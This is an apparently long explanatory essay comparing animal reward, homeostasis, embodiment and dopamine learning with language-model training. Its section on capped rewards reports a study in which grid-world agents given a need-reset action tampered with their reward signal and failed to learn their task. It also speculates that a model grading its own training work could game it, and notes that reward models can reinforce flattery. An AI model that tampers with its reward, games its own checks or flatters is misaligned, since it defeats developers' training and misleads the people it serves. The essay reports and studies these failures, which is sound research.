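A drink is rewarding at once, although the water takes time to reach the blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and texture to estimate how much a drink or a meal will reduce the body's need. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth pecked more at first, then less as their thirst went away. Others received it through a tube straight into the stomach and never learned to peck the key, so the learning depended on taste. When researchers delivered part of the water each way, animals stopped after the same total amount, regardless of how much of it they had tasted.

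Biological reward therefore resembles a reward model in that each is a quick substitute for something slow or hard to measure, and each can be wrong. Animals will work for saccharin, for example, even though it has no calories. For very rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. If T is 5, the third meal in the table is worth +1 instead of −4, so the person eats it. A fourth would be worth −7, so the person stops there. The bonus makes the person eat past the set point before stopping, which is roughly what overeating looks like.

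### A score does not know what came before

A reward model's input contains no record of how often the language model has given an answer in training, so a cheerful apology scores the same the thousandth time as the first. The text loss used in pretraining has even less to do with need, because its calculation includes no quantity that could run low.

Training has an effect that resembles satiation. As a kind of answer becomes normal, its score gets closer to the average, so its advantage shrinks towards zero. Similarly, the text loss pushes the right token up less as the model's predictions improve. But in both cases the push fades because the model has learned, rather than because a need has been met. The text loss never pushes the right token down because the model has seen it too often, whereas the third meal in the table has a negative value.

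Annotators may dislike five apologies in one reply, and the reward model can learn this from their choices. It can then penalize excess within one answer, but not excess that builds up across many answers. The penalty that keeps a model close to where it started resembles a bodily drive more closely, because it measures distance from a fixed point. But it limits how far the model's probabilities move, regardless of how much of anything the model has received.

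Engineers could build needs into a machine, and some have done so in simulation. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints and two internal nutrient levels. The reward came almost entirely from reducing the squared distance between the nutrient levels and their set point, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. The animals learned to walk to red and blue food and balance the two nutrients. Changing the rules of their metabolism reproduced different feeding patterns known from real animals. So language models lack needs because of how developers train them today, not because of a limit on what gradient descent can do.

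### Does a limit on reward make an agent safer?

Homeostatic reward has a ceiling. When the rewards are added up over time, the steps in between cancel out:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Drive can't fall below zero, so the total reward can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. In the table, the first two meals earn 16, which is the maximum. If the person then gets hungry again, back to a deficit of 4, this counts as a loss of 16, and dinner only makes up for it. With an ordinary reward of one point per success, the total can keep growing without limit.

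If rewards are simply added up, a period of near-starvation doesn't lower the total as long as the animal recovers by the end. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this problem by giving more weight to rewards that come sooner. They prove that an animal that maximises this weighted reward also minimises its deviations from the set point, weighted the same way.

An agent whose total reward is limited has little to gain from extreme behaviour, though this may not make the agent safe. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, proposed safety benchmarks built around goals with this kind of limit. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether the limit protects the reward from tampering.

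Metoyer's agents were small neural networks that moved around a grid. In the main task, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1 point. The agents also had three artificial needs, for seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and relieving it was rewarding. Drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. Metoyer proved that no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs, whether or not early rewards counted for more.

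Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and then reach the goal. This plan gave a reward of at least 1.46 on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, while an agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75. With the reset available, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 runs with the reset learned, while all 20 without it did.

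Metoyer calls this wireheading, the usual term for an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. The term doesn't quite fit, because the agents with the reset didn't use it compulsively. They behaved almost at random, and when their needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than chance. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random would hit the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low and give it nearly all the available relief without any learning. The many small rewards would also obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

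The satisfaction signal itself was useful. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs learned the task from the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the needs added, and 1 of 20 with both the needs and the reset. Deducting 0.01 points per reset raised the last figure only to 3 of 20, but deducting 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20, although Metoyer had predicted that the larger penalty would not be enough.

Agents without a reset could also go wrong. When needs grew fast, 18 of 20 runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. This behavior earned less than reaching the goal would have, and it didn't persist in the second task.

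The experiments used two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, so the failure rates don't show how often a language model would fail in the same way. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a limited reward is safe from tampering. The agents failed to learn the task even though the limit removed the incentive to abandon it.

### Another's need

The girl in the earlier example has needs of her own, and her brother's tears may also affect her. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated a much simpler version of that situation, modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent had food and its partner had none. At each step, the agent with food could eat it or pass it across. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and a high level had a one-in-ten chance of dropping at every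 step. The game ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

In one version, the agent's drive depended only on its own energy. In another, it could also observe the partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't observe the partner, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own. A fourth version combined observation with this coupling. Agents learned to share food only in the two versions with coupling, and observation alone made no difference.

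The same thing happened when the agent had to carry food along a corridor and judge the partner's energy from its outward expression. Pairs lasted about 356 steps when the agent could only judge its partner's state, 2,147 when their drives were only coupled, and 2,625 when both conditions held, though the margins of error for the last two overlap. In the simpler game, observation clearly changed how agents helped. Agents with coupling alone passed food constantly, while those that could also see their partner's energy tended to pass it when the partner was low.

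Observation alone failed, which isn't surprising. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the best move for an agent whose reward depends only on its own energy, and knowing that the partner is starving doesn't change that reward. The simulations add the finding that a coupling of one half is enough to produce sharing, even in an agent that can't see whom it is helping.

A language model can often tell from a message that the writer is upset. This makes it like the observing agent, unless its training also rewards it for responding well. Post-training usually does, because annotators tend to prefer kind replies. But the reply's score doesn't depend on whether the person feels better afterwards. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the agent gained only if the partner's state improved. Empathy may similarly link a person's own reward to how someone else feels.

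### Can a language model stop at enough?

A model with no bodily needs might still manage someone else's, as a nurse can run a feeding schedule without being hungry. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, a model had to keep one quantity near a target for 100 steps while random changes raised or lowered it. At each step, the model saw the full history, chose how much to add, and received its rewards and penalties as text. Both models mostly succeeded.

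With two independent quantities, both models often let one of them far exceed its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept quantity A within about 10 units of its target of 100 but let quantity B rise almost 11,000 units above its target. It increased its servings of B by five at a time, reaching 325 at step 99. Under the task's formula, that serving brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. In another run, the model balanced both quantities well for 41 steps before it lost control of one of them.

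In a related task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals, each of which gave less reward as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on giving every unit to the first goal, which ended at 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. Telling the models to keep the goals balanced helped but did not stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of an agent that maximises one number without limit. They also suggest that the models had started to copy their own recent answers. Servings of 20, 25, 30 and 35 look like a number series, which a program trained to continue text may well extend. This second explanation seems more likely for that run, since a reward maximiser would have responded to the penalty. Each model had ten runs, some of them successful throughout, and the paper gives no overall failure rate.

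Both models are also old and small, and other evidence suggests that ability matters a lot here. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had groups of identical models share a simulated fishery for twelve months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half of the stock in their first harvest and still had fish at the end of the year. GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models tested typically took more than 70 per cent at once and ran out of fish within two months. The much stronger models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way as GPT-4o mini.

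Rules can also supply the restraint. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), copies of GPT-4.1 Mini requested shares of a common resource. The measure of overclaiming was 0.64 with no limit on requests, 0.07 with a limit that the models could see, and zero when they were also told to ask only for what they needed. Most of the improvement came with the limit rather than with the appeal to need, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it is suggestive at best.

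None of these experiments gives a model a need. The rewards are numbers in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change when it does badly. The experiments measure how well a model follows a description of a need over many steps, when everything else in its input also influences what it does.

### What hunger and fullness predict for a model

Findings about deprivation should not carry over to model training. An animal that has gone without salt learns faster about salt, but going a million training steps without a high score for politeness does not in itself make a model's update from the next one larger. Rare successes can produce large updates because they stand out from the average, but that is an effect of surprise and would also occur in an animal that wasn't hungry.

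The lack of satiation is the more important difference. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery. A person who receives constant compliments may eventually tire of them, but the reward model will score the millionth flattering reply as highly as the first, and training will keep favouring flattery as long as some replies flatter more than others. Developers have to add any stopping point themselves, with a penalty, a better reward model or an explicit rule.

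In the homeostatic account, animals avoid gambles because a large shortage does disproportionate harm. Basic reward training maximises the average score, so a certain 5 is worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. If a trained model is cautious with money, its caution probably comes from the text it learned from and the preferences of annotators, and it needn't increase when the model's resources run low.

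A model can still write convincingly about hunger, and if a prompt tells the model it hasn't eaten for two days, it may well choose a sandwich over a book. This would be good evidence that it has learned how hungry people behave. To show satiation of its own, a model would have to value something less after getting more of it, even when no text in its input mentioned that it had got more.

The predictions change if developers start training models on signals that do fill up and run down. The homeostatic formula would then apply directly, and so would the problem with the reset. Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen if a language model graded its own work during training and could easily meet its own standard while real success remained rare. The grid worlds provide no evidence for or against this, but it would be fairly easy to test.

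## Can text stand in for a body among other people?

A model that has never eaten can predict what a hungry person will choose, because people have written so much about hunger. It is less obvious that text is enough for learning about harm, comfort and fairness. The girl in the earlier example had fallen over, cried until someone picked her up, and lost toys to other children before she could use any of these words, whereas a language model learns the words without having had such experiences.

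Grounded cognition is the theory that concepts get their meaning from perception, action and feeling. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) describes it as a challenge to an older view in cognitive science that concepts are abstract symbols tied to none of the senses. If the theory is right, a learner who knows about harm only from text is missing part of what "harm" means. The opposing view is that language already conveys most of what people learn through their bodies, since they talk about it constantly.

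When people read about an action, the parts of the brain that control movement often become active. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) points out that this activity could be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant. A better test than measuring brain activity is to find learners who lack some of the experience and see what they fail to learn.

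### Which comes first, the world or the word?

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that AI development has reversed the natural order. A child first builds a model of the world by handling things, and uses it to predict what will happen if she acts. Words come later and attach to what she already knows. She has probably dropped a few things and seen some break before she understands that a cup is "fragile". Many robots, by contrast, run on a language model to which engineers have added images and movements.

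Pezzulo and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the brain's navigation system. Cells in the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex track an animal's location. Researchers have found a similar pattern of activity in the entorhinal cortex when people compare fictional characters who differ in competence and popularity. Pezzulo's team takes such findings to mean that abstract thought reuses circuits that evolved for moving around.

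Pezzulo and colleagues may well be right about how human thought develops, but a different kind of learner might not have to develop in the same order. They concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners may end up with similar representations of some things, such as space.

The main reply to them is that text-trained models work very well. *Language writ large* (2025) suggests that constraints built into human language, which become visible at a very large scale, may explain how models manage without any sensory or motor experience. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify these models as models of the mind, and that the test is whether they measurably differ from people on the concepts for which grounding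 should be important.

### Acting in the world and sensing oneself

A body lets its owner act on things and people, and it signals its own condition through hunger, warmth, pain or a racing heart. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call these external and internal embodiment, and think AI research has concentrated on the external kind. A robot with a camera and an arm can learn that stoves burn things, but unless something in the robot registers damage to itself, it learns this only as a fact about stoves.

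Kadambi and colleagues consider the internal signals special because an animal's survival depends on keeping them steady. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, and to the homeostatic account of reward, value comes from this internal sensing.

Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models lasting internal variables, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, which change over time and alter the model's rewards. They expect this to require new feedback connections and changes to reinforcement learning. They suggest testing whether a model will rest or look for "food" when that conflicts with its task, and whether models whose internal states affect one another will share resources. They hope that such models would also care more about people. They cite simulations like Yoshida and Man's, in which agents helped each other only when their needs were coupled.

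So far this is a proposal, and the paper's most vivid example of what models lack doesn't support it very well. The example is a picture of about a dozen dots on a person's joints, which people immediately see as a body. One version of Gemini, Google's model, mistook it for a constellation. Later versions recognised the figure, but all the models that Kadambi and colleagues tried in October 2025 still failed when the figure was tilted by 20 degrees. The models improved without any internal states, so the remaining errors look like a problem with vision.

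The suggested tests also share a weakness with the BioBlue experiments, since a language model could pass the resting test just by following a description of a need in its prompt.

### What a live person adds

Babies already have bodies, so experiments on them can separate what other people contribute to learning from what the senses contribute. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether babies can learn the sounds of a language without a speaker present. Between six and twelve months, babies become much worse at hearing differences between sounds that their own language doesn't use. The researchers gave nine-month-old American babies twelve 25-minute sessions of Mandarin over four weeks. Native speakers read to them, played with them, looked them in the eye and used their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

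Afterwards, the babies heard one Mandarin syllable repeated. If they turned their heads when it changed to a similar syllable, they were shown a mechanical toy. The Mandarin group scored 65.7 per cent and the English group 56.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Five hours of Mandarin had brought the American babies to about the level of babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. The effect showed no sign of fading over the 2 to 12 days between the last session and the test.

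Other babies got the same material from the same speakers on high-quality video or as sound alone. They heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

Researchers often say that social contact "gates" early learning, meaning that a live person enables learning that a recording can't. This claim needs some caution because only 10 of the 16 babies who started the live Mandarin sessions completed them and the test. The recordings were a separate experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign babies to a live speaker or a recording. The babies also paid less attention to the recordings, with average ratings out of 5 of 2.79 for video and 1.48 for sound alone, compared with 3.53 for live Mandarin. Attention may not be the whole explanation, since the video group paid much closer attention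 than the sound group but showed no more learning. However, with 15 and 13 babies in those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

Recordings are enough for some kinds of learning. The eight-month-olds who picked out golatu and tibudo learned from a synthetic voice, and Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person matters more when the input is as complicated as natural speech. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* lists other examples. Babies aged 8 to 10 months regained their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and one-year-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. Social contact therefore helps with some things, but learning without intention doesn't always require it.

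Learners may benefit from getting a response, rather than from company as such. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with particular sounds, and the babies began to use the same sound patterns. The babies didn't pick up the patterns when the mothers' replies came from recordings that weren't timed to the babbling. Kuhl and colleagues mention similar findings in zebra finches. Young finches ordinarily need to see and interact with an adult to learn its song, but blindfolded ones can learn if they interact with it by pecking and grooming. Young birds can also learn from a recording if they press a key to play it.

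Pretraining is closer to the unsynchronised recordings, since the text is the same whatever the model predicts. Models still learn language from it, so the need for a responsive partner must come from something about babies. Perhaps a partner helps them concentrate on speech and ignore other noises, such as slamming doors. A model doesn't need that help when engineers have already selected the text. In reward training, the feedback does depend on what the model writes, but it is only a score.

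These experiments all concern sounds, faces and rhythms, and none tested whether babies need a live person to acquire a value. In Woo and colleagues' study, babies favoured the helpful rabbit after watching recorded puppets. The Mandarin result doesn't show that people can't learn kindness from a recording, let alone that a model can't learn it from text.

### What people born blind know about colour

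People born blind can learn about colour only indirectly, mostly through language. Many blind people still know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts. They also know that colours form a circle, and can reason about why things have the colours they do. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people's knowledge of objects and events usually learned about by sight strongly resembles that of sighted people.

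*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people share more of their understanding of colour for natural things like bananas, and for objects whose colour has a purpose, like stop signs, than for other manufactured objects. One plausible reason is that people have more to say about why a stop sign is red than about why a particular mug is blue. If so, language is a good source for learning about the things people explain. That should include harm and fairness, because people argue about them so often.

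People also seem to pick up emotional associations through language. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people and people with ordinary colour vision connected colours with emotions in much the same way, whether they saw patches of colour or only the colour words. The researchers concluded that adults probably don't need normal colour vision to make these associations, because they can draw on language and general knowledge.

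Blindness removes only one sense. A blind child still falls over, gets hugs and goes hungry, and she learns about colour from people who answer her questions. When she hears that red means danger, she already knows what fear feels like. Her success in learning about colour shows how much language can add to the experience of having a body, but not what language could do for a learner that has never had one.

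### What models recover from text

A text-only language model is a more extreme case than any blind person. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with existing ratings from thousands of people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images. Seven of the 18 scales, such as how good or bad a word is and how exciting it is, weren't tied to any particular sense or movement. Six covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much people experience the thing through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, head or torso.

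GPT-3.5's ratings of good and bad closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Agreement was much weaker for movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations of 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 on actions of the foot and leg.

The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. On the seven general scales, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no good evidence that it did. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those comparisons involved GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that understanding it may depend more on having a body.

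GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. Images probably don't explain all of the advantage, because GPT-4 also matched individual people's taste ratings far better than GPT-3.5 did, and taste has almost no relation to vision in people's ratings. The two models also differed in other ways that OpenAI had not made public. For sensations inside the body, GPT-4 matched individual people's ratings about as well as another person would, although it had no such sensations. This suggests that a model can learn which words people connect with their internal sensations without sensing its own state.

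Training can improve the weak areas too. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained models further on human ratings of sensory and motor experience. The gap narrowed, and the improvement carried over to other languages and to related senses. It didn't carry over to a different type of task, as one might expect if the models had learned more about how people fill in rating scales than about what the experiences are like. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the more basic difficulty that language may already contain so much sensory information that nobody can cleanly separate linguistic from sensory sources.

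Rating tasks are also easy for a model because the question names the relevant feature. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind. Someone thinking about art might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and checked whether models and people used the same categories for the same words. They also ran an ordinary rating task on 14 scales, including morality.

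| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first listing task, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings and internal states. Their answers were much more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing, so Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text will close the gap. The researchers also found features inside two small Gemma models that tracked people's ratings of emotion and social meaning, so the models have this information but don't use it as people do unless asked for it.

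The size of the gap partly depends on the comparison. In the first set of answers, people responded to German words while the models got English translations, though the second set produced a similar gap. Developers also train chatbots to give clear, informative answers, which may favour definitions over feelings. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would show how much of the gap comes from this training.

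The contrast between the tasks still illustrates why Shah and colleagues distrust matching behaviour on its own. A model may rate justice as highly emotional when asked, then leave emotion out when it writes about justice unprompted.

### Knowing that something hurts

Pain is a harder case than colour because it is closely tied to harm. A few people are born unable to feel it, and Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of some of them while they watched others in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, two regions that respond to observed pain became active both in these people and in the comparison group. Among those who couldn't feel pain, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy had more activity in two frontal areas.

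So people can respond to a kind of suffering they have never felt. Growing up among people who wince and cry gives them plenty of chances to learn what hurts. But a brain scan can't show how accurately they judge someone else's pain, and the link with empathy suggests that some of them compensate by drawing on other feelings, such as fear, sadness and loneliness, which they have presumably felt. Like blindness, the inability to feel pain removes only one part of bodily experience.

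Seeing someone in pain also changes how most people feel. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (2019) describes an experiment by Loggia and colleagues in which people watched an actor receive painful heat. They then felt more intense and unpleasant pain from a hot stimulus themselves, especially if they felt positively towards the actor. Someone could know exactly how much the actor was suffering without their own pain changing.

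Pezzulo and colleagues' argument is strongest on care for others, which they claim depends in humans on bodily feeling, empathy and attachment. The competence of text-trained models is good evidence that, for most practical purposes, a learner doesn't need a body to know what "harm" refers to. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about care, because the tests of concepts don't measure care. For example, one of Xu and colleagues' prompts asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", which a model can answer correctly without being aroused by anything.

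Findings about what people consider harmful, comforting or unfair should therefore carry over to text-trained models fairly well, with more errors where the answer depends on physical detail that people rarely write down. This knowledge doesn't determine how a model uses it. A nurse and a torturer both need to know what hurts, and a model trained to comfort people could get the same 0.90 for good and bad as one trained to torment them.

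## What do feelings teach that a loss or a reward score does not?

Knowing what hurts isn't enough to make a person want to prevent it. The person also has to register the hurt as bad, which seems to depend largely on affect, meaning feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant and more or less arousing. Psychologists call how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is its valence. When a girl hits her brother, hears him cry and feels awful, the feeling may stop her from hitting him again right away and make her less likely to hit him next week. Only the second effect is learning. Part of that learning seems to follow the same arithmetic as the reward training of a language model, so whatever feelings add must be something other than that arithmetic.

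### Learning from surprise

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s as a turning point. Once a rat had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, Kamin added a second cue to the first. The rat learned nothing about the second cue because it already expected the outcome and so wasn't surprised by it. The second cue was just as close to the outcome in time, so closeness in time isn't enough for learning.

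Rescorla and Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. For a single cue, it comes down to

new V = V + α(r − V)

where V is the reward the animal expects after the cue, r is the reward it gets, and α is the learning rate, the share of the error that it corrects each time. Suppose a monkey gets 1 unit of juice after every flash of light, starts out expecting nothing, and has a learning rate of 0.1.

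| Trial | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

The expectation rises less each time because the surprise shrinks. If no juice comes on the fourth trial, the error is −0.271 and the expectation drops to 0.244. With two cues, the formula subtracts their combined prediction from the reward. If the light already predicts the full unit, adding a tone leaves an error of zero, and the animal learns nothing about the tone, as Kamin found.

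In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto extended the rule from whole trials to the moments within them. They called the result temporal difference learning:

error = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the monkey has learned about the light, the error comes at the flash, which it can't foresee and which raises the expected reward from about 0 to about 1. The juice itself then causes no error. If it fails to arrive, the error is about −1. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported this pattern in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys' midbrains. Steinberg and colleagues later used Kamin's procedure on rats and stimulated their dopamine neurons directly. The rats then learned about the second cue, so the signal can cause learning rather than merely accompany it.

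The advantage in the policy gradient is calculated by nearly the same subtraction. The mocking reply scored 1 when the average was 4, and the model learned from the shortfall. The methods are similar because computer scientists built reinforcement learning partly on research with animals. They differ in where r comes from and what the error changes. The experiments measured neurons firing and behaviour, not how an animal felt, so dopamine is at most the part of a feeling that drives learning.

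### Is dopamine really a prediction error?

Researchers have repeated the 1997 result in several species but have also found dopamine signals that the formula doesn't predict. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the error pattern is clearest in neurons that reach the ventral striatum, and neurons that project elsewhere often behave differently. Even in the ventral striatum, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some theorists can explain this with a small change to the formula.

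Other dopamine results are harder to match to reward training. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded from rats while they learned to predict cues that had no value. Dopamine tracked the rats' errors about these cues as well as their errors about rewards. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes another signal, in mice, that is tied to movement and strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does after a sound. Mice can't learn from this signal which response brings a reward, but it helps to stabilize responses they have learned through reward. Both signals look more like pretraining, because neither depends on whether anything good happened.

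The time between trials also affects how much animals learn from each one, but α in the Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't depend on it, and the basic gradient step has no term for it either. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn this, while those that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Total training time was about the same, roughly an hour and a half, so the extra trials in the first group didn't speed up learning. Learning scaled similarly when the tone predicted a shock.

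Burke and colleagues favour a rival theory, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* traces this idea to a 2022 study by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues. In 2025, Qian, Burrell and colleagues changed how reliably cues predicted rewards and found that dopamine followed prediction errors when those errors were calculated using the animals' beliefs about the task. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argued that this vindicated the standard theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) disagrees, suggesting that the animals may have treated different cues for the same reward as interchangeable, which would also fit the backward-looking theory.

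It is therefore too early to claim that the brain and reward training run the same algorithm. A much safer claim is that dopamine helps animals learn what goes with reward, and that expectations strongly affect how much they learn.

### Which connections should change?

A learner that has detected a bad result still has to work out which of its many connections to change. This is the credit assignment problem, and gradient descent solves it with a method called backpropagation.

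In a tiny example network, two neurons feed one output. One extra unit of activity in the first neuron raises the output by 2, and one extra unit in the second lowers it by 1. If the output is too low, backpropagation works backwards from the error through these two effects, giving the first neuron a correction of +2 and the second a correction of −1. Each weight leading into a neuron then changes in proportion to that neuron's correction multiplied by the activity that came in through the weight. The same calculation gives each of a language model's billions of weights its own correction.

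Dopamine spreads to large groups of neurons at once. In the tiny network, both neurons would get the same signal, that things went worse than expected. They could still learn from it if their activity varied at random, because results would tend to be better when the first was more active and the second less so. A rule that strengthens whatever came before a good result will eventually find the right changes. This is quick with two neurons, but the more neurons there are, the harder it is to pick out the effect of any one of them.

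The cortex also seems to have more precise teaching signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) connected a few neurons in a mouse's brain to a display it could see. The mouse earned a sugary reward by making one group of four or five neurons more active and another group less active. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* (2026) reports that mice learned this within a week, and that the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that take in input. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

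The experiment rules out the simple view that a brain has only one imprecise signal while a network has exact ones. It doesn't show that brains use backpropagation, and the task was artificial.

Reward training calculates exactly how each weight affected the probability of the answer, but as with the mocking reply, a single score doesn't show which words in the answer led to it.

### Many teachers in one brain

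Brains also have more than one kind of reward. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) and a steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The learning subsystem learns throughout life from rewards and other signals that the steering subsystem supplies. Evolution largely fixed the steering subsystem. Its signals cover play, exploration and company as well as food and warmth, so an animal can learn skills long before they help it survive or breed.

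Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to a different compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning. Songbirds have a reward that depends on memory. A young bird stores an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond when its own notes move closer to the stored version or further from it. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it. In mice, a disproportionate number of distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and Byrnes's theory requires complicated inborn machinery in those regions.

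The steering subsystem can't have inborn rules about exam results or famous scientists. Byrnes therefore proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter could later respond to a joke that activates some of the same learned patterns. Asterisk's essay treats the theory as promising but far from validated in its details.

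A reward model gives each reply a single score. If a false reply and a cruel reply both score 3 points below average, training discourages them equally strongly, although an annotator would have disliked them for different reasons. Developers can use separate scorers for accuracy and kindness, but the usual update needs a single advantage, so the scores must be combined before the weights change. The model can still learn to tell falsehood from cruelty because the replies themselves differ, but the training signal doesn't distinguish the two faults.

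### Surprise that is neither good nor bad

The loss used in pretraining depends only on the probability the model gave to the next word, not on whether the text describes something good or bad. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The guard laughed and kicked the prisoner", and the model gave "prisoner" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61, and the upward push on the word's score is 0.8. In another passage, a nurse holds a patient's hand, and the model gave "hand" a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11, and the push is 0.1. Training makes the author's next word more likely in both cases, but it changes the model more after the sentence about the guard. If the model had predicted the two words equally well, the pushes would have been equal.

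A reward prediction error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The text loss is never below zero, so its sign can't make this distinction. A child who hears the sentence about the guard also learns which words go together, perhaps with the help of the value-neutral signals that Costa and colleagues found. But she may feel sorry for the prisoner at the same time, and nothing in the text loss corresponds to that feeling.

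Representing a value is different from adopting it. Accurately representing what a sadist enjoys lowers a model's loss, and so does accurately representing what the victim fears.

Pretraining still affects a model's values. If kind replies to distress are more common in the training text than cruel ones, the model will produce them more often. A steady tendency to favour kind replies counts as a value on the definition used here, so in one sense the model does prefer kindness. But the tendency reflects how common such replies were in the text. If the text had contained more cruelty, the same loss would have produced a crueller model just as readily.

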